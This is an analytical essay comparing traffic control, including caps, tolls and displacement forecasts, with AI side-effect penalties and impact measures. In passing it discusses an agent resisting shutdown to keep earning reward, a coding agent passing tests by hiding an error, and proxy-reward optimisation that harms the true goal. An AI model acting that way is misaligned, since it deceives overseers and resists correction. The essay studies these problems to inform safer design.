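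Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. The researchers then let the weight rise during training while the average was below the target and fall while it was above. With this method the designer chooses only how fast the weight adjusts, and 15 of the same 20 values worked as that speed. Accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

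An adjustable weight could still go wrong on the two roads. Suppose the agency re-optimizes completely every day under the unsquared penalty, and the weight rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the local trip and 19.33 minutes. The weight would hover around 0.5. The agency would empty the motorway on one day in twelve and do nothing on the other eleven. The local trip would average 19.33 minutes, as required, but total travel time would average 193 minutes, which is worse than with no control. Ramirez and colleagues found that the simplest version of their method also failed to settle in the cosine example, and they fixed this by damping the adjustments. A road agency could limit how much it changes in a day, or apply the cap to each day separately.

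A cap also makes an agency easier to hold to account. Anyone with a watch can check whether a driver has waited more than four minutes at a Minnesota ramp meter. Ramirez and colleagues point out that loosening a stated limit is visible, while lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

However, a cap forbids every breach, even one that would prevent much greater harm. In the one-lane example from the Twin Cities, the four-minute cap raised total delay from 55 vehicle-hours to 349, and a moderate penalty on ramp waiting would have allowed waits longer than four minutes. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that people are willing to trade off, and quantities with no clear threshold. Total delay is one such quantity, but a limit on how long anyone may have to wait for other people's benefit is closer to a requirement.

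### A baseline that moves with demand

A fixed cap on the local road works only if demand stays the same. The next table shows the effect of the 19.33-minute cap on quiet, ordinary and busy days.

| Units travelling | Local trip without control (minutes) | Units the cap lets the agency divert | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 19.33 | 0 | 0 |

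The cap allows too much diversion on the quiet day and none on the busy day. A rule that the local trip may take at most 1.33 minutes longer than it would have without control saves 1.33 minutes on all three days. The saving is constant because the travel-time functions are linear. But while the agency is diverting traffic, it cannot observe how long the trip would have taken without control.

Traffic researchers estimate what would happen without a control by studying real places where it is absent, such as the Twin Cities during the shutdown, other American cities, and London streets far from any filter. These baselines include drivers' real responses, even ones nobody would have thought to model. However, collecting them is slow and sometimes dangerous, as the extra crashes during the shutdown showed. An impact measure instead simulates inaction. A program can do this before every action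 without disrupting real traffic, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator.

Inaction can be dangerous, for example when an agent is driving a car. Lindner and colleagues criticize simulations in which an agent takes one action and then does nothing, because an agent that jumps could not then plan its landing. Simulating a ramp meter this way would cause a similar problem. If the meter turned the signal red for a planned ten-second hold and then did nothing, the signal would stay red, and the short hold would look like a permanent closure.

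Like Armstrong and Levinstein, Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes, because a penalty on every changed detail could stop an agent from acting at all. Traffic engineers already do something similar when they evaluate averages over several weeks. Holding one car at a meter changes which vehicles meet at every later junction, but these differences largely cancel out in the averages.

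### What the penalty registers

A penalty restrains an agent only if the penalty includes the harm the agent causes. Overman and Bayati show that the weight needed to make an agent choose its default action depends on how much the agent gains from the alternatives and how large a penalty its overseers assign to them. On the two roads, each minute saved on the motorway adds two minutes to the local trip, so a weight of 0.5 is enough. If the monitors detected only a tenth of the added delay, the weight would have to be 5, and if the local road had no monitors, no weight would be enough.

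Monitoring chosen highway corridors, as New York's health department did, can miss harm elsewhere. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't need a list of places to monitor, because it penalizes changes in a program's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. But a program that controls a motorway doesn't travel on the local road, so a traffic jam there might not affect that ability unless at least one auxiliary goal involves moving something along that road.

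Economists have also studied how to extend toll coverage when an authority can toll only some roads. Verhoef proposes a simple procedure for choosing which roads to toll, and reports that it worked surprisingly well in a small model of a city like Amsterdam.

A numerical example from Kido and Masuda suggests that tolling every road can matter more than tailoring the toll to each group of drivers. Two groups choose between two roads, and one group values time twice as highly as the other. The net benefit of travel is 11,509 when both roads are tolled. When only one is tolled, it is 7,964 if everyone pays the same toll and 8,234 if each group has its own. Separate tolls recover less than a tenth of the benefit lost by leaving the other road free.

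### Penalties that count improvements

AUP penalizes changes in either direction, which would be a mistake on many roads. If the motorway and the local road lie end to end, persuading one unit of drivers to stay at home saves one minute on the motorway and two on the local road. A penalty on any change in local minutes would be 2λ. With λ above 0.5, this would exceed the motorway saving and the agency would do nothing. Local drivers would then miss out on a benefit because of the same weight that protects them from displacement in the other layout.

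In New York, a two-way penalty would count the time saved on unpriced trips against the toll. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that discovers a costless way to capture carbon dioxide while doing another job. The system should use the method, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. A traffic authority can safely penalize losses alone because a toll has no means of preventing its own shutdown. The second-best toll also counts reduced congestion on a complement road as a benefit. Designers of a capable AI agent have to decide whether they worry more about losing unexpected benefits or about the agent gaining power.

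### Where the weight comes from

On roads, the purpose of the policy can determine the weight on the side-effect penalty. Suppose the agency minimized the total time of all motorway drivers plus λ times the total time added on the local road. The right λ would be 1, because the policy aims to save time and a minute is worth the same on either road. Any λ between about 0.85 and 1.18 would still save some time. The second-best toll of 2 minutes likewise follows from the external costs on the two roads.

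An AI system's side effects are rarely measured in the same unit as its task. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty weight λ usually has to convert the impact measure's units into the reward's, as well as express how much the designer cares about side effects. For example, the task of carrying a box doesn't determine how many points to deduct for a broken vase.

A price can be useful without being exact. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) compares constant tolls with tolls that vary over time, in models of New York's toll zone and the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The constant tolls performed well on revenue and the total cost of travel. This result concerns how a toll varies over time, not the harm from ignoring an untolled road.

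Verhoef and Small found that even a well-chosen second-best toll could hurt drivers who care moderately about their travel time, while benefiting those who care least and those who care most.

### Revising the controls after deployment

Traffic authorities often correct their mistakes after introducing a scheme. Minnesota replaced its metering rule, and London boroughs removed some of their filters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that people revise an AI system's objective in a similar way, and add that the system must not hinder them. Public bodies can also obstruct revision, as Transport for London did when it withheld unfavourable survey results.

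Late or inaccurate reports of harm weaken the guarantee that Overman and Bayati prove for their adjustable penalty weight. If reports arrive up to D steps late, the limit on the average loss rises by D divided by the number of steps so far. With daily decisions and a 60-day delay, the increase is six percentage points after 1,000 days and continues to shrink. Random errors also average out over time, but a steady bias does not. If the monitors always understate the loss by five percentage points, the true average can stay five points above the target indefinitely. A sensor network that misses a congested street would produce this kind of bias.

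Some checks are possible before anyone is harmed. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing a system in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, much as a bank might test a trading program on past prices and then on extreme ones. They also suggest that a high impact score should prompt a request for the designer's guidance. On the two roads, the agency could pause for a traffic survey whenever the local trip became a minute longer than expected.

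### Compensation and offsetting

New York's toll programme includes a fund for communities that might receive diverted traffic. Impact researchers would call this offsetting, which they often treat as a fault. Lindner and colleagues propose that offsetting is undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task, as when the robot returns the vase to the conveyor belt, but desirable when it removes a by-product of how the agent did the task.

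By this test, most of the fund's spending is desirable offsetting. Cleaner refrigeration units at the Hunts Point market counteract fumes from detours, which the toll was never meant to cause. Undesirable offsetting would be using the revenue to attract cars back into Manhattan until traffic returned to its old level.

An agent with a stepwise baseline would have no incentive to set up such a fund, because later repairs would not reduce its penalty. With an ordinary inaction baseline, the agent could reduce its penalty by cleaning the air, but also by bringing the cars back.

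Krakovna and colleagues proposed preventing the second result by rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent harmful offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore later side effects. Many tasks have no finishing point. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to identify the effects of reaching the goal, and allowing the agent to offset everything else. They don't yet know how to extend this to tasks without a finishing point, such as running a toll.

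Neither field's method determines whether compensation is enough. An impact measure might show that average air quality had returned to its baseline, even though the people who received filters were not the ones breathing fumes from the diverted traffic.

### Effects that nobody listed

Much of this comparison may be unfair to impact measures, which are meant for effects that nobody has listed. Traffic engineers have a map, so a motorway agency knows that the local road exists even if it has no sensors there, and it can install some.

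This is a serious objection, but impact measures also depend on choices about what to count. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty of λ for each tonne of waste. Suppose two reactions each yield ten tonnes of product, but one also produces two tonnes of toxic waste and the other five tonnes of oxygen. The scores are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ, so no positive λ makes the system choose the harmless reaction. It chooses the toxic one when λ is below 5 and shuts the plant when λ is above 5. Someone still has to specify that oxygen is harmless and the other waste is not, which is part of the list the penalty was supposed to replace.

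Traffic engineers' lists have gaps too. The Twin Cities evaluators could not account for all the vehicles that disappeared from the freeways, and no road sensor counts people who have given up a trip. A real shutdown can reveal some effects that nobody predicted if evaluators measure broadly enough, but only after people have been harmed.

The engineers' approach therefore works better when the affected places are known, people's responses are hard to simulate, and mistakes are reversible. Generic penalties are better suited to permanent damage that a simulator can predict. In the gridworld tests, these penalties stopped an agent from wedging a box in a corner even though nobody had listed that as an outcome to avoid. A motorway controller could use both methods by capping delay on each known local road and penalizing irreversible changes anywhere else.

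## Which system structures predict displacement

Before choosing between a cap and a penalty, a designer needs to know whether displacement is likely and whether it would leave people worse off overall. A small shift in load raises the total cost to everyone when the marginal cost is higher where the load goes than where it came from. On a road, a unit of load is one driver, and the marginal cost is that driver's travel time plus the delay they cause others.

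### The marginal-cost rule

Suppose an agency turns a few drivers away from the road it measures. A share s of them move to an unmeasured road and the rest give up the trip. At user equilibrium the first drivers to leave lose almost nothing themselves, because they were nearly indifferent between the two roads or between driving and staying at home. Only the external costs matter, so the change does net harm if

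s · e_U > e_M

where e_M is the external cost of a trip on the measured road and e_U the external cost on the unmeasured one. In the ten-unit example s is 1, e_U is 4 and e_M is 8, so the first diversion helps.

The answer holds only for the next small step. Once the agency has moved traffic, the comparison must also include the time that diverted drivers themselves lose. With six units left on the motorway, extra traffic adds total travel time at a rate of 22 minutes per unit there and 30 on the local road, so diverting more traffic adds a net 8 minutes per unit. Time spent in a queue that keeps drivers off the motorway also counts as harm.

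An agency can estimate external costs from travel times alone. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula,

x · t′(x) = 4 · (t − t₀)

so the external cost of a trip is four times the delay each driver experiences. In the textbook's two-route example both routes take 21 minutes, but the short one takes 10 when empty and the long one 20. Their external costs are therefore 44 and 4 minutes. (The 4 in the formula is its exponent, which changes if engineers fit a different curve.)

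At a bottleneck with a steady discharge rate, an extra vehicle makes the queue one place longer until the queue clears, so the total delay it adds equals the time the queue has left to run. If the queue clears at 7 pm, a driver who joins it at 5.15 pm adds an hour and three quarters of delay, split between that driver and everyone behind, while a driver who arrives at noon, when there is no queue, adds none.

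### Where the load goes

The share s depends first on whether the unmeasured road is a substitute or a complement. Before New York's toll began, Edward Glaeser of Harvard told the Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, that the toll would displace drivers who only pass through the tolled area, but should relieve the roads leading to it if the area is their destination. On those roads s is negative, because each driver who stays at home removes a vehicle from them as well as from the tolled area.

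How far this relief extends depends on which trips people give up. In New York, Cook and colleagues found that trip durations fell by less than speeds rose, which suggests that the toll mainly deterred shorter trips. Short trips use few roads outside the zone, so giving them up removes little traffic from distant streets.

On substitute roads, s depends on whether the total load can shrink. If the number of trips is fixed and there is only one alternative road, s is 1. The London traffic counts imply that s is between about 0.05 and 0.19 for the boundary roads.

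A low share can still come with a net loss of time. Residential streets are rarely congested, so e_M is close to zero there, and a few extra vehicles on a crowded main road could add more delay than the filters remove. Low-traffic neighbourhoods are justified by safety, quiet and cleaner air. An analyst who leaves these out of the external cost will get the wrong answer from the rule.

### Room at the receiving end

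Displacement does little harm when the part of the system receiving the load has spare capacity, but more when delay there rises steeply with load. The harm also depends on how many people are already there, because each of them loses time. In the navigation-app example with three units of local drivers, the app users stop switching when both roads take 19 minutes. One more unit of traffic then adds 9 minutes to other drivers' total travel time on the motorway and 16 on the local road, so the last users to switch do net harm.

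A small unmeasured group creates a different problem, because its losses hardly affect the total. In the example of the car stopped on its ramp, the 20 cars on the highway save 10 seconds each, which offsets 200 seconds of extra delay for the stopped car. With 100 cars on the highway, the savings would offset almost 17 minutes. The rule therefore needs a separate limit on how much any one person can lose.

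Delay outside the measured area jumps when a queue outgrows its ramp or boundary road and blocks the junction behind it. An engineer can estimate when this will happen from the length of the road and the rate at which vehicles arrive.

### Slack, responses and strength

An optimizer can improve its metric without taking anything from the unmeasured part if the system starts with enough slack. A freeway where traffic flow has broken down is wasting capacity, so a controller can recover some of it without making anyone much worse off. In the one-lane example, moderate metering removed most of the delay, and the stricter setting only lengthened the ramp queues. Past harmless improvements are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because the optimizer may not have used up the slack yet.

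Other people's responses can reduce displacement, as when drivers avoid a slower boundary road, or make it worse, as when drivers switch to a road given more green time. An engineer can check for this by calculating the effect of an adjustment twice, once with everyone's route fixed and once after drivers respond. In the two-road signal example, the adjustment shortens the average trip if routes stay fixed but lengthens it once drivers respond.

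The last predictor is the strength of the optimizer. In the ten-unit example, diverting up to 1.33 units does no net harm, so an agency with little power over drivers could pursue its narrow score safely. Pan and colleagues varied training time, information quality, network size and precision of control. In an Atari game, longer training at first improved both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. In a simulated pandemic, more testing gave the policy better information, yet the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

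### The cases side by side

| Case | Predictors that matter most | Prediction | Made when? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Cities ramp meters | Freeway wastes capacity after breakdown; ramps store the queue | Catastrophe if the meters go off | Before | Freeway trips took 22% longer, but ramp waits had outweighed the freeway savings in four of eight cases |
| London low-traffic neighbourhoods | Substitute main roads; trips can disappear | 400 to 1,600 more vehicles a day on each boundary road | Afterwards, from a fixed-trip model | Average rise of 77; much longer delays on some roads |
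| New York toll, cars | Complement roads; public transport available; steep delay curves | 0.4% less driving in the rest of the city (official), or 2% less in the region (rival model) | Before | Faster traffic outside the zone |
| New York toll, trucks | Substitute highways; no other mode of transport | 2% more trucks on the Cross Bronx Expressway, 16% more on the RFK Bridge | Before | No rise in early bridge counts; mixed evidence on pollution |
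| Jakarta car-pool rule | Number of car trips can grow; roads may clog | No road ends up slower than the unrestricted road had been | Afterwards, from an equilibrium model | Delays rose on restricted roads and on many others |
| Navigation apps | Substitute streets; fixed number of trips | More traffic on side streets, or on main roads, depending on the model | Simulation only | No field test |
| Adaptive signals | Drivers follow the green time | Network capacity can fall | Theory, from 1979 | Later models agree |
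| Simulated merging car | One waiting car against many; no limit on the wait; strong optimizer | None | Explained afterwards | Larger policies stopped the car for good |

The table makes the predictors look more reliable than they are. It has about as many predictors as cases, so an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find a predictor that fits. Only the Minnesota engineers and the New York forecasters made their predictions before seeing field data, and both were partly wrong.

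Researchers will be able to run a better test when the toll for cars rises, as planned, to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Cook and colleagues used their fitted delay curves to predict how speeds would change if each entrance to the toll zone lost another tenth of its vehicles. They predicted that speeds would rise by about 3 to 6 per cent in the Holland Tunnel and on the Williamsburg Bridge, and would hardly change on the Manhattan Bridge during the day.

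### New York's forecast of diversion

The toll's planners reasoned much as Glaeser did. MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Final Environmental Assessment* (2023) points out that truckers cannot switch to a train, so those who only pass through Manhattan must pay, cancel the trip or go around. MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation* (2024) forecasts that the $15 toll then planned would reduce truck trips through the zone by 55 per cent, while total traffic would rise by 2 per cent on the Cross Bronx Expressway and by 14 per cent, or 20,273 vehicles a day, on the RFK Bridge.

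Traffic on the bridge rose by about 1,000 vehicles a day in 2025, a twentieth of the forecast. The lower launch toll of $9 does not explain the gap, because one of the MTA's seven earlier scenarios had a $9 toll for cars, and the smallest rise forecast in any of them was 18,742.

Trucks did not appear in the expected places either. Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, compared weekday truck counts before and soon after the launch. On the two bridges that carry traffic from the Cross Bronx to Queens and Long Island, the count went from 4,057 to 4,013. On the RFK Bridge it went from 2,045 to 1,973. (The MTA's forecast implies about 15,000 trucks a day there, so the two sources must define trucks differently, and only the direction of change is comparable.)

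The most likely reason is price. *One Year Later* (2025), a blog post about the toll's effects on the Bronx, quotes the Hunter College study's finding that a five-axle truck would save only $3 by taking the slow Cross Bronx instead of entering the zone. For through trucks that use the Queensboro Bridge, the Bronx route costs $31 more. The toll for large trucks was $21.60 at launch instead of the planned $36. At the planned rate, the $3 saving could have been as much as $17, so more truckers might have diverted. The planners correctly identified a fixed load and a substitute road, but s also depends on how much drivers gain by switching.

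The forecast diversion also depended on the toll's design. Across the MTA's seven scenarios, the forecast increase on the Cross Bronx ranged from 50 to 704 trucks a day. The agency had added one scenario, which charged trucks and cars the same toll, to reduce diversion.

Charles Komanoff, a transport analyst, recalls in Streetsblog NYC (2025) that before the launch he and the former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz had suggested the opposite, that less gridlock might attract trucks back to Manhattan from the Bronx. The MTA reported after a year that traffic on the Cross Bronx had fallen by 7.4 per cent and truck traffic by 4.3 per cent. The toll can hardly account for all of this. If its only effect was to remove 11 per cent of trips into the zone, two thirds of the vehicles on the expressway would have had to be heading for the zone to produce a fall of 7.4 per cent.

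The forecasts also differed on how much driving would fall. Streetsblog NYC's *BPM?* (2022) reports that the official model predicted a fall of 0.4 per cent outside the zone, while Komanoff's predicted 2 per cent across the region. Speed data cannot show which was closer, because both falls could have the same effect on trip times. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, 2 per cent less traffic on roads at capacity cuts trip times by about 1 per cent, as does 0.4 per cent less traffic on roads at twice capacity. Cook and colleagues' estimate for unpriced trips is also about 1 per cent.

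The forecast overestimated diversion but was still useful. Rachel Weinberger of the Regional Plan Association told Streetsblog that the model described one possible outcome so that the city could prepare for it. The overestimate also shows how uncertain such predictions are, even with a detailed map and a survey of household travel. Stanford economist Caroline Hoxby told the Kent Clark Center that nobody had good estimates of how the cost of entering the zone affected traffic elsewhere, and that anyone claiming to know was guessing.

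### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The marginal-cost rule applies beyond roads to any system where an optimizer can move work, delay or risk from one place to another and somebody can compare the costs. But several of the facts that make traffic predictable are missing in AI systems.

A driver who leaves one road either takes another or does not drive, so with a single alternative road the share s cannot exceed 1. Harm from an AI system has no such limit. If a coding agent passes its tests by hiding an error in a file that a hundred other programs use, removing one visible failure may create a hundred hidden ones. If the agent fixes the error instead, the share is zero because no harm moves elsewhere. A designer therefore cannot tell from a fall in measured failures how much harm to look for elsewhere.

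A road network has a map. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a list of its permissions, which covers the files it can change, the people it can contact and the money it can spend. The list shows where the agent can act directly but not the indirect effects, such as those on people who rely on a file it changes.

Researchers have studied drivers for a century, although Boyles and colleagues caution that people, unlike trusses or beams, can behave in ways that are impossible to predict. Much less is known about how users and other AI agents will respond to a new system. Unlike a city that introduces a toll, however, AI developers can restart a simulation from the same state thousands of times, with and without the optimizer.

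### A check before deployment

Developers can measure most of the predictors in a limited trial. They can compare the score with an audit of what it omits as they increase the system's size, training time, precision of control and access to information. Because damage can appear suddenly, the trial has to include the strongest version they intend to use. One procedure is:

1. List the places where unfinished or rejected work could go, including people who give up.
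2. Switch the optimizer on for randomly chosen periods and count the change in each place.
3. Measure the cost of one extra unit in each place, at quiet and busy times.
4. Compare the cost added with the cost saved, and check the largest loss to any one person.
5. Repeat at each stronger setting.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run its customer chat and scores the system on minutes per chat. Customers who don't get an answer can call a phone line that another department runs. On trial days the system ends 100 chats early, which saves those customers 8 minutes each, or 800 minutes in total. Phone calls rise by 60, and another 30 customers give up.

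A call takes 10 minutes. If all the extra calls come at quiet times, they take 600 minutes, which leaves a saving of 200. That is a net gain only if the 30 customers lose less than about 7 minutes each on average by giving up. At busy times, every extra call also adds 5 minutes to other callers' waits. The total is then 900 minutes, so the system does net harm even without counting the customers who gave up.

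The company should randomize by day instead of by customer. All callers share one queue, so if half the customers used the old chat system on the same day, they would also wait longer on the phone, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the delay.

A weaker setting might end only 40 chats early and send 10 customers to the phone line. It would save 320 minutes and add 150 even at busy times, so the company could use it as long as few customers gave up.
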